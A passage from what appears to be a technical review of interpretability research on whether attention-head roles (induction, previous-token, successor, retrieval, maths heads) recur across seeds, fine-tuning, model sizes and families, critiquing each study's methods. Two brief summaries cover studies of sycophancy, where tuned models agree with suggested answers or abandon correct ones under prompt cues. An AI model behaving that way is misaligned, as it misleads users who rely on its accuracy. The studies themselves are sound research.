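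Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training, made the heads of different runs more alike. The benefit was clear in the deeper designs and in those without feed-forward parts, and weight decay hardly affected how well the models predicted text. Bali's team tried it because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in 25 of the 26 designs, but eight designs have only two layers, and a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. In the other 18, it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96.

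The benefit may be partly superficial. Smaller query weights tend to make a head spread its attention more evenly, and two heads with even attention look alike even if their roles differ.

### How much of the dip comes from the measure?

Taking the best match raises every score, as the earlier calculation with 8 and 64 candidates showed. Each layer has the same number of candidates, so this alone would not make scores dip in the middle layers. But Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single model and found that those in the early and late layers also resemble one another closely. If all eight heads of a layer attend in nearly the same way, any of them is a good match for any head in another run.

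The best-match score could dip sharply in the middle layers if unrelated heads are less similar there than in the first layer. Suppose the similarity between unrelated heads averages 0.95 in the first layer, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.45 in a middle layer, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of eight independent candidates would then score about 0.98 in the first layer and 0.66 in the middle one, even if no head had a true counterpart in the other run.

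A better test would compare a head's best match in another run with its best match among the other heads of its own model. If the match in the other run is no closer, it is weak evidence about the head's particular role. This test would be too strict for heads that have a near-duplicate in their own layer. Bali's team has both kinds of similarity scores but did not compare them this way. Without this comparison, the score of 1.0 in the first layer is weak evidence that each head there has its own counterpart, and the score of 0.70 in the middle layers is weak evidence that heads there don't.

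The team also found that the residual stream is more stable across runs than the heads that write to it. However, it measured the stream with CKA, which compares activations, and the heads with the cosine between attention patterns. The two measures have no common scale, so a CKA of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean more agreement than a cosine of 0.7.

The team used a version of CKA computed from the distances between prompts. If all prompts are nearly the same distance apart in both models, the score is close to 1 even when the two arrangements are unrelated. Shuffling the prompts in one model would show how high the score is for unrelated arrangements. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would put both sets of results on the same scale.

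The finding is still plausible because different training runs of the same architecture predict text about equally well, and later layers receive information only through the residual stream. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from experiments on a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, that models trained from two different seeds learn the same features but represent them along different directions, which a rotation can align. If this holds in larger models, the residual stream could carry the same features across training runs even though the components that produce them differ.

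### Readable concepts in unstable layers

These results complicate the claim about concept patterns. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues could best distinguish most concepts in layers 10 to 16 of 32 (relative depth 0.31 to 0.50). Bali's team found the least stable layers in an overlapping range, so concept probes do well near the depth where heads are least reproducible.

The two findings are compatible because a depth profile averages over the heads in each layer. A middle layer could get the same average from one excellent head in one run and several middling heads in another, like layers 2 and 3 of the toy model.

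A probe also doesn't depend on which tokens a head attends to, as long as the head picks up the information. Suppose urgent messages often contain both "today" and "immediately". If a head attends to "today" in one training run and a head in another run attends to "immediately", their attention patterns would differ, but a probe could detect urgency from either head. By the middle layers, earlier heads may also have copied this information to several other tokens, giving later heads more places to find it.

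Depth may be more constrained than the choice of head. A head can only use what earlier layers have prepared, while small random differences decide which of the heads in a layer takes on a role. There is some evidence for this:

- *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how the heads of a small model relate to different kinds of token and found very similar large-scale structure in four seeds, judging from plots.
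- When Bali and colleagues plotted heads from all their runs by the similarity of their outputs, the heads clustered by relative depth.
- *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token. They emerged after about 1,000 training steps in different seeds, but their positions varied considerably, including the layers they were in.

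The last result suggests that even the layer can be partly a matter of chance.

None of these studies directly tested whether a concept's depth profile recurs between seeds. Chen's team probed one run of each model, and Bali's team did not train concept probes. But Bali's team has published the weights of all its runs, so others could train the same probes on each one. The concept would have to be simple, such as the sentiment of a review, because models this small probably can't track what several characters know.

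### Six seeds, six sets of heads

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) follows a model's ability to repeat a secret code through six training runs. The model has 51 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads. Xu trained it on simple children's stories mixed with passages that contain a code and, later, a prompt to repeat it. The model learned to repeat the code in all six runs.

To find the responsible heads, Xu measured how varied each head's output is at the point where the model has to answer. Take a head's outputs for 2,000 passages and let $\sigma_i$ be their strength along the $i$-th of their main directions. The participation ratio is

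$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all outputs lie along a single direction and 10 if they spread equally over ten. In the run with seed 42 (s42), the ratio for four heads in the first layer rose from about 2 to more than 20 as the model learned the task. These heads had begun to attend to the code, so their output varied with it.

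In the other five runs, the chosen heads are in the last three layers, with four to six heads per run. Some positions occur in more than one run, including head 13 of the last layer, which occurs in three, but the overlap is no more than expected by chance. Counted over the ten pairs of runs, there are five shared positions, and the earlier formula for overlap within layers predicts 5.1.

Xu removed heads in s42 and in s271, one of the five other runs, and reports how often each model still gave the right code:

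| Heads removed | s42, step 4,000 | s271, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| The four first-layer heads chosen in s42 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| The four late heads chosen in s271 | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads from the last two layers | 84.4% | 51.8% |
| Four other first-layer heads | 84.7% | Not reported |

The s42 results are convincing because removing its four heads destroyed most of the ability, while removing four others from the same layer did no harm. Removing any one head left accuracy at 59.6% or higher, so no single head was responsible. The late heads that matter in s271 made almost no difference in s42. Even when Xu removed all 32 heads in the last two layers of s42 later in training, accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 94.1%.

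The s271 results are less clear, and the paper describes them inconsistently. A figure caption says that removing the heads chosen in one seed has no effect in another. But in the table, removing the first-layer heads chosen in s42 did slightly more damage in s271 than removing s271's own late heads. Xu accepts this in the text and calls the four first-layer heads common to both seeds.

That would be an unlikely coincidence, because head numbers have no shared meaning between seeds. If s271 also relied on exactly four of the 16 heads in its first layer, the chance that they had the same numbers as in s42 would be 1 in 1,820. It is more likely that many first-layer heads matter in s271 and that removing almost any four would hurt. Testing this requires removing four other first-layer heads from s271, a test missing from the table.

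The selection of heads was also less clear-cut in s271. The participation ratio of the chosen heads varied by 9 to 11 over training. Xu gives 11 as the upper limit for heads in the first layer, so some first-layer heads may have scored as high as the chosen ones.

Some of the variation between seeds could come from noise in the search for important components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran an automated search for important connections between components three times on the same models, under five conditions. Of the connections specific to one condition, 87% to 89% appeared in only one of the three searches. Connections common to all five conditions were more reliable, with 60% to 82% appearing in all three. But search noise can't explain the difference between s42 and s271, because removing the late heads had opposite effects in the two runs.

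The experiment also shows that depth does not always recur. Five of the runs use late heads, but s42 performs the same task with heads in its first layer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) mentions a similar case where one further seed of a small bracket-matching model reached comparable accuracy with specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. If a concept, like these tasks, can be computed at such different depths, averaging over heads won't make its profile stable. But these are tiny models with artificial tasks, and Xu leaves open whether seeds differ as much in models trained on ordinary text.

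### Further training leaves many heads in place

Xu also studied continued training, using a 124-million-parameter model trained for 17,600 steps on one collection of web text and then 8,000 on another. Xu tracked induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to "B". The same five heads exceeded Xu's threshold for this behaviour before and after the switch in training text, a Jaccard index of 1.00.

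This result isn't luck, given that there were 144 heads to choose from, but the test was easy because both collections are English web text, the second phase used only about half a billion tokens, and the model was already well trained. Xu notes that training for longer, or switching to code or other languages, might have moved the roles to different heads.

Instruction tuning is a larger change in the kind of text, but Su and colleagues found that 19 of 20 top heads for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B remained top heads afterward. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that the heads representing the task a prompt sets largely overlap between the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and have comparable causal effects.

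Pandere and colleagues found significant overlap in Llama, Qwen and Gemma for the heads that matter when a prompt contradicts a learned fact. Their baseline is the overlap between two sets of heads drawn at random from the same pool, regardless of layer. If the important heads cluster at certain depths, this baseline is easy to beat, and the within-layer shuffle described earlier would be a stricter test.

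The results are more mixed for following instructions, which tuning is meant to change. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models the same simple tasks through either worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, or written instructions. For each kind of prompt, they selected the 20 heads whose average output most increased the probability of the correct answer when copied into an uninformative prompt.

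In Llama 3.2 3B, seven heads were in the top 20 for both kinds of prompt, and in Llama 3.1 8B, four were. Fewer than one would be expected by chance. The counts were the same for the base and tuned versions, which Davidson's team takes as one sign that tuning doesn't change the heads for worked examples. But the seven shared heads in the base model could be different from the seven in the tuned one, and the comparison doesn't directly count the heads common to both versions.

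The heads used only for instructions did change. In the base models they were on average several layers deeper than the heads for worked examples, but in the tuned models they were at almost the same depth. So the tuned models seem to use different heads for instructions. Even if the heads for a concept such as "dog" stay the same after tuning, the heads for the behaviour that tuning targets may not.

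### Tuning changes how strongly heads act

Even when the same heads remain important, their influence can change. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared each head's effect in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that suggest an answer. The ten early heads with the largest effects in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116 there and 0.051 in the base model.

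This more than twofold increase is probably an overestimate, because choosing the ten strongest heads in one model favours heads whose measured effect happened to be high in that model. Across all early heads, the slope between the two versions was 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase. The prompts also differed, because the tuned model received them in its chat format and the base model has no chat format.

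A head can look inactive in a base model simply because the prompt doesn't resemble a conversation. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied how often models abandon a correct answer because of a cue in the prompt, and found that base models already contain the heads responsible. On questions where a tuned model gives in to the cue, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised a base model's rate from 22% to 69% without any training. Brief training on 200 examples of code brought the rate to about the level of a model tuned on 939,000 examples, and interventions on the same eight heads reversed 37% to 58% of the changed answers.

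Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) emphasised how heads change in an earlier study, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OPT-6.7B on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. They scored each head by multiplying its attention weights by the gradient of the model's error, which measures how sensitive the error is to those weights. The scores changed within the first steps of training and became more evenly spread over the heads. In Llama3-8B, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all heads have equal scores and close to 1 if only one head has a nonzero score, fell from 0.50 to 0.33.

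These results are consistent with the overlap between base and tuned models, because the score reflects how much a head matters for a task, not what the head does. A head can matter more while still attending to the same tokens. Gradients also depend on the model's error, so fine-tuning on a task can change many scores without changing any head's role. In Chen's fine-tuned Llama model, probe accuracies rose in the last layers, so the heads there carried more information about the correct answer after training. That information may have come from earlier layers, without any change in what these heads do.

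### When can head positions be compared?

Comparing heads by position makes sense only if the models share starting weights and a layout. This is true of a base model and its tuned version, two checkpoints of the same run, or two models tuned from the same base. Pruned models are a borderline case. Llama 3.2 3B was pruned from the 8B model but has 24 heads per layer instead of 32, so matching their heads would require knowing which ones Meta kept.

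Because the two versions share weights, comparing their heads is meaningful, but a head's role may still have changed. Low overlap between the heads selected in each version has several possible causes. Researchers can rule out some of them by giving both versions identical text, in addition to any test in chat format, and by selecting heads again on new prompts within one version. If two selections from the same model share only 14 of their top 20 heads, an overlap of 14 between the base and tuned models isn't evidence that tuning changed anything.

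For separately trained models, including different seeds of one design, researchers have to match heads by what they do or compare whole layers.

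## Do heads with the same role appear across sizes and families?

Researchers have looked for heads with particular roles in models from several developers, with 31 million to more than 30 billion parameters. Most of the roles occur in most of the models, but at different depths and in different numbers of heads. The best-documented roles are finding and copying tokens, which help with almost any text, so they are an easier case than concepts such as belief or deception.

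### Four roles and how researchers detect them

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on previous-token heads. Suppose "Anna Keller" appears early in a text and "Anna" appears again later. At "Keller", a previous-token head has added the information that "Anna" came before it. At the second "Anna", an induction head uses this information to attend to "Keller" and makes it a likely next word. Because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output, it must be in a later layer. This is consistent with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which reports induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one.

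Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored the heads of 12 models on sequences of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. The score adds up the attention that each repeated token $r'_i$ gives to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Dividing by the total attention puts the score between 0 and 1. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by using their meaning.

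A successor head raises the probability of the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, detected it from the model's weights. For a token $t$, they computed

$$\text{scores}(t) = W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

where $W_E$ turns the token into a vector, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first feed-forward part, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ converts the result into a score for every possible next token. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A successor head has to pass for more than half of the tokens in eight series, including numbers, months and letters. The numerals 1 to 200 make up about two thirds of the items, before counting spelling variants, so a head could qualify by counting alone.

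Retrieval heads copy information from a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. A head copies a token if, while the model generates that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the hidden sentence. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, its score is

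$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu's team averaged this over about 600 tests and counted every head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to improve long-context models through these heads, uses the same criterion for copying.

The table compares the four roles. The papers in this section number layers from 0.

| Role | Models | Share of heads | Depth |
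|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE | 3–6% in three models of the 1-billion class | Mostly layers 0 to 3, with strong heads as late as layer 11 |
| Induction | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2, Qwen2.5, OLMo, OLMoE | About 1–4% | Mostly early to middle layers |
| Successor | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, but not GPT-2 Large | 1 of 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B | Layer 12 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B |
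| Retrieval | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi, Qwen1.5 | 3–6% | Heatmaps only |

The shares depend on the cutoffs. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads in each model, so every model has induction heads by their definition. In Pythia-70M, which has 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head.

Successor heads are the easiest to distinguish from heads without the role. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scores eight times as high as the next one, and on 64 prompts with numbered lists it contributed more to the correct next item than any other head. Gould and colleagues also found that it responds to features for a number's last digit, and they found similar features in Pythia-2.8B and a medium-sized GPT-2 model. This is evidence that the models share a way of representing numbers, as well as having heads with the same effect on the output.

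But GPT-2 Large has no successor head, and the heads differ between the models that do have them. The successor heads in all the tested Pythia models worked for Roman numerals, which were not among the eight series, while the best one in the original Llama-7B did poorly on them. The successor head in Pythia-1.4B also helps to complete acronyms.

### A role can recur but matter less in larger models

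People long regarded induction heads as the main reason language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads, whose output summarises the task. They chose the function-vector heads by measuring how far each head's average output restores the right answer in prompts with shuffled answers, much as Davidson's team chose its heads for worked examples.

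Few heads rank in the top 2% as both induction heads and function-vector heads. Seven of the 12 models have no such heads, and the overlap in the others is 5–15%. But function-vector heads have higher induction scores than about 90–95% of heads, so removing the top induction heads also removes some of the function-vector effect. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads did. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types of heads mattered about equally.

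Induction scores hardly change with model size, so the role recurs even though its importance for this ability varies. Function-vector scores vary more. Yin and Steinhardt tentatively attribute the very low scores in Pythia-70M to its small size and those in Llama 2 to its architecture.

Heads can also change roles during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads start as induction heads and gradually lose that behaviour, but no head made the reverse change. Two models with similar heads could therefore have different maps of head roles because one has trained for longer.

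### A small induction circuit in six models

Xu tested six models on 2,000 sequences in which a random pair "A B" appears once among filler tokens and "A" appears again at the end. A head counted as part of the induction circuit if it attended to "B" at least 50 times as much as to other tokens. Xu then compared the effect of removing these heads with that of removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The 51-million-parameter model from the six-seed experiment was too small for this test.

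| Model | Heads removed | Correct before | Correct after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 124M | 6 of 144 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 2 of 144 | 4.7% | 0.05% | Not reported |
| Pythia 410M | 11 of 384 | 3.7% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

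For the first two rows, Xu chose the heads in other ways, and three of the six heads in the 124M model are actually previous-token heads. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning each layer has many feed-forward parts but uses only a few for each token.

The drops are consistent, but the models are so bad at the task that they have little ability to lose. OLMo's 1% accuracy is 20 correct answers out of 2,000, and it got 44 right with three random heads removed. In OLMoE, removing random heads accounted for 3.5 of the 4.8 points lost.

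The random control is also noisy because it used a single draw. When Xu repeated it eight times with larger sets of heads in Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. The result on ordinary web text is more reassuring, because removing OLMoE's four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did at points where the next word had appeared before.

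The number and location of the important heads differ between models. In OLMo, two heads produce almost the whole effect, while in Pythia 1B, removing 99% of the ability takes six heads and removing all of it takes 11. OLMo's three heads are in layers 2, 4 and 12, and Pythia 1B's are in layers 4 and 7. Xu's abstract gives a circuit size of 3 to 6 heads, but Pythia 410M has 11.

Induction's dependence on previous-token heads also recurs. Removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads from each of the three larger models reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.3%. In Pythia 1B, none of the removed heads is an induction head, so the drop there can't be due to removing induction heads themselves.

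### One extreme previous-token head per model?

Xu also reports that each of the three smaller models has exactly one head with an extreme preference for the previous token. That head is in layer 6 of 12 in the 124M model (relative depth 0.50), layer 3 of 12 in Pythia 160M (0.25) and layer 5 of 24 in Pythia 410M (0.21). Its relative depth therefore differs even among these small models.

The preference scores are 27,776, 81,792 and 23,634, but they make the heads look more unusual than they are. Xu defines the score as attention to the target divided by what it would get if attention were evenly spread. With 256 tokens, that ratio could not exceed about 255. The calculation must instead divide by the head's own average attention to other tokens, as in the six-seed experiment. If a head gives a share $a$ of its attention to the previous token, its score is then

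$$\frac{a}{(1-a)/255}$$

On this reading, the three heads give 99.1%, 99.7% and 98.9% of their attention to the previous token. The ratio grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1, so heads with nearly equal attention can have very different ratios.

The larger models don't fit the pattern as well. Pythia 1B has two heads with scores above a million, so both give more than 99.9% of their attention to the previous token. OLMoE's three best heads score 5,178, 2,369 and 2,088, and give the previous token about 95%, 90% and 89% of their attention. Only OLMo has a clear leader, which gives the previous token about 98%, compared with 72% for the runner-up. All the models have strong previous-token heads, but the claim that each has exactly one is doubtful.

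### Is the share of specialised heads constant?

According to Xu, 17–19% of heads do identifiable specialised work regardless of model size. Xu ranked the heads in three models by how varied their outputs were during training, then counted how many of the top heads fit one of six attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token, the first token or the current token. The counts were 28 of 144 heads in the 124M model (19.4%), 27 of 144 in Pythia 160M (18.8%) and 65 of 384 in Pythia 410M (16.9%).

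However, Xu examined only 20.8% of the heads in each model (the top 30 in the first two and the top 80 in the third), so the share of all heads that fit a pattern could not exceed 20.8%. Among the examined heads, the proportion that fit a pattern varied more than the headline figure, falling from 93% in the 124M model and 90% in Pythia 160M to 81% in Pythia 410M. The three models also span a 3.3-fold range of sizes, not the 8-fold range that the paper gives.

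Xu presents a second count as independent confirmation. It includes every head that attends to the induction target more than a head would attend to a random token in 99% of cases, which gives 18.1% in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M. But the similar percentages could be a coincidence, because the two methods count different things. The second includes heads with even a slight preference for the induction target, whereas the first found only one head among the top 80 in Pythia 410M whose main pattern was induction.

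The second count gives 25.8% in Pythia 1B, 4.7% in OLMo and 27.3% in OLMoE. Xu therefore limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale, and says that it is not universal.

### Retrieval heads within and between families

In every model that Wu and colleagues tested, about 3–6% of heads have a retrieval score above 0.1, and 45–73% have a score of zero. Removing the top 50 retrieval heads lowered every model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50, while removing random heads lowered scores much less. The strength of the retrieval heads varies somewhat between models. Llama-2-7B-80K has 12 heads that copied at least one token in every test, and Yi-6B-200K has 36.

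Wu's team also correlated the retrieval scores of different models head by head. The correlation exceeds 0.8 between a base model and versions made from it, for example by chat tuning or training on longer texts, but is below 0.1 between families. The high correlation supports the earlier finding that many heads keep their roles after further training. One of the derived models is Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that Wu's team presumes was built from Mistral 7B, so its similar scores are probably inherited.

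Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to different training recipes, but it would also be low between two models trained with the same recipe and different seeds, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The families could even have the same depth profile. Suppose two models each have 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and 5% of the heads are retrieval heads, placed at random within the same ten layers. If each head is counted only as a retrieval head or not, the expected correlation is just 0.12. With the same 15 layers instead of ten, it is 0.06. These values are low because most of the variation is between heads in the same layer, where the order is random.

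Comparing families would require correlating their depth profiles. Wu's team has the data to do this, but the correlations it has published can't be used for that comparison.

### Maths heads and "universal" heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for heads by their effect on test scores. Removing each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B separately takes 1,024 test runs. They instead removed random sets of heads, recorded the accuracy $y$ after each removal, and estimated the effect $x$ of every head from

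$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the intact model's accuracy, each row of $\Phi$ marks the heads removed in one run, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The fitting method, Lasso, pushes most estimated effects to zero, on the assumption that few heads matter for a task. About 100 runs were enough to find some important heads.

In three Llama and three Qwen2.5 models, all instruction-tuned, removing each model's top five maths heads lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 23 to 61 percentage points. The average over general benchmarks fell by at most 1.3 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads caused most of the drop. An earlier study had found that the same two attend to the first and second number in a sum, which is independent evidence for their role in this model. In the other models, the heads share a role only in the sense that removing them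 hurts maths.

The method is less reliable at identifying exact sets of heads. With 100 runs, it found on average only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when the team removed heads one at a time.

Bair and colleagues also conclude that abilities are more concentrated in larger models, but their results don't support this consistently. In Qwen2.5, the drop on maths was largest for the 7B model (61 points) and smallest for the 14B model (23 points), and the drop on code was largest for the smallest model. Also, the drops are measured in percentage points, so a model that starts with a lower score can't drop as far.

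A different result on size is more relevant to head maps for concepts. In the two small Llama models, removing a single head reduced accuracy to chance on both WMDP and MMLU. WMDP is the hazardous-knowledge test behind the "harm" concept of Chen's team, and MMLU is a general knowledge test with the same multiple-choice format. The team found no such head in Llama 3.1 8B. The head appears to handle the multiple-choice format, so two sizes of one model family may use different kinds of head to answer the same questions.

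Some heads, which the team calls universal heads, affected several tasks at once. They are in layer 0 or 1 of all three Llama models and in layer 0 of two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B has none. The table shows the head with the largest effect on maths in each model, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Head | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
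| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 1, head 29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Layer 1, head 23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Layer 1, head 31 | −41.8 | −31.6 | −2.2 | −23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 0, head 3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Layer 0, head 27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

"Universal" is too strong, since the swearing and rhyming scores fell only slightly in two of these five cases and rose in the other three. General benchmark scores also fell only slightly in the Qwen models. But without head 29 of layer 1, Llama 3.1 8B does more than give wrong answers. It repeats sentences from its own reasoning, or writes the same function for prime numbers whatever the programming task.

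The similar positions are not independent evidence that such heads recur. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B both have universal heads at positions 29 and 31 of layer 1. The chance that two unrelated models with 32 heads per layer would have the same pair is 1 in 496. But Meta made the small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, so they probably inherited these heads. The only evidence from outside the Llama family is one head in each of two Qwen models.

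### Does grouped-query attention concentrate a task in one head?

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use separate keys and values for every head, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The models were tested on three tasks: indirect object identification, continuing repeated random sequences, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. In indirect object identification, the model should continue "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". For each task, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table gives the number of heads removed. For factual recall, the first figure is for facts the individual model knows, and the second is for facts all three models in its family know.

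| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts (own / shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 / 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 / 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 / 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 / 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts how concentrated a task is better than model size does. The unit of removal differs between the families, though, which may account for some of the large apparent contrast. Venkatesh reports that each removal in Qwen2.5 disrupts a whole group of query heads, six in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two.

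Six removals affect up to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in the 7B model, compared with 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models, so the advantage on induction disappears when query heads are counted. On indirect objects, one removal in Qwen2.5 affects more heads than the two to five that must be removed in Pythia. Only the difference on facts remains large. A fairer experiment would remove Pythia heads in groups of six or seven, or remove single query heads in Qwen2.5.

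The location of the main head is also puzzling. For indirect objects, it is in the last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B (layer 23) but the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models (layer 0). In the Pythia models it is in layers 8, 12 and 16. Venkatesh describes the Pythia pattern as a shift to deeper layers, but the relative depths are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.50.

This jump may reflect general damage from removing a layer 0 head, rather than the larger Qwen models identifying the indirect object in their first layer. Layer 0 is the first place where tokens exchange information, and each key-value head there serves half of the query heads in the 1.5B model and a quarter in the 7B model. Removing one sends distorted vectors to every later layer, which could disrupt almost any task. The main head for facts is also in layer 0 of these two models, as expected if removing a head there causes general damage.

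The universal heads make this explanation more likely. In Qwen2.5-7B, Venkatesh's main head for facts is head 0 of layer 0. It shares its keys and values with heads 1 to 6, including head 3, the universal head whose removal hurt both maths and code. The two studies may have found the same sensitive part of the first layer.

Venkatesh found that removing a random head from the middle layers caused no damage, but this is weak evidence about layer 0. Better controls would be to remove another key-value head from layer 0 and to measure how well the damaged model predicts ordinary text.

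The results on facts are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Venkatesh's text gives both one and eight as the number of removals needed, while the table gives one. If eight is correct, the number drops sharply between 0.5B and 1.5B, which Venkatesh calls a phase transition, but if one is correct, only the location changes, from layer 4 to layer 0. The text also attributes accuracy losses of 97.2% and 92.8% in the larger Qwen models to removing a single key-value head, but according to the table's caption, all heads in layer 0 were removed.

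Even without these problems, the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The prompts also differed, since Pythia had to complete sentences about facts while Qwen2.5 answered questions.

Xu's results also show that the number of heads induction seems to depend on varies greatly with the test. Pythia-1B, which has no shared keys and values, lost 94% of its induction accuracy when three heads were removed, whereas Pythia-1.4B needed 22 removals in Venkatesh's test. Xu counted correct answers, which were rare to begin with, while Venkatesh measured the probability of the right token, which can decline gradually. The two also disagree about whether Pythia-160M can do induction. Venkatesh found that its predictions on repeated sequences were worse than guessing, while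 Xu found that it answered correctly in 4.7% of cases and lost this ability when two particular heads were removed. Both findings can be true if the model is usually confident in a wrong token and occasionally right.

### What does "different architecture" cover?

Every model in these studies is a decoder-only transformer with attention in every layer. The "different architectures" that Gould's team studied are GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. Other models differ in whether heads share keys and values, or in whether they use a mixture-of-experts design, which gives the model several feed-forward parts to choose from but leaves the attention heads unchanged. Every mixture-of-experts model here except OLMoE is presumably derived from an ordinary model. The recurrence of roles is therefore evidence about one broad design, trained by different developers.

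Changing how attention works can prevent heads from taking on a role. Wu and colleagues point out that the first version of Mistral 7B, whose heads could read only a limited window of recent tokens, failed the hidden-sentence test, while the second version, with full attention, passed. They added in April 2024 that they knew of no model with only linear attention or state-space layers that passed the test. Such layers replace the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary. Hybrid models combine these layers with a smaller number of ordinary attention layers.

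If only every fourth layer of a 48-layer hybrid model has ordinary attention, only 12 rows of its head map can be read in the usual way, and its depth profile has 12 points instead of 48. A peak at a relative depth of 0.5 might then reflect where the developers placed an attention layer, and a low score in an attention layer might mean that one of the three layers before it had already added the information.

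Linear attention layers can also have heads, and a probe can read their outputs as before. In its simplest form, such a head keeps a matrix $S$ and updates it at every token:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad r_i = S_i q_i = \sum_{j \le i} (k_j \cdot q_i)\, v_j$$

The sum resembles ordinary attention with $k_j \cdot q_i$ as the weights, so researchers could look for previous-token or induction patterns in them. But these weights can be negative and need not add up to one, and many designs also let older entries fade. So thresholds from ordinary attention, such as 50 times the average weight, would not apply.

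Components other than attention heads can also perform a head's role. Some state-space layers mix each token directly with the few before it, which could replace previous-token heads. A hybrid model that combines these layers with attention might then continue repeated sequences well even if it has no previous-token head. Probing the residual stream after every layer would be a safer way to compare it with an ordinary transformer, because both models have a residual stream.

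## Do similar patterns show that models use the same mechanism?

Similar head maps are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Getting from the maps to the mechanism takes three inferences, and each of them can fail:

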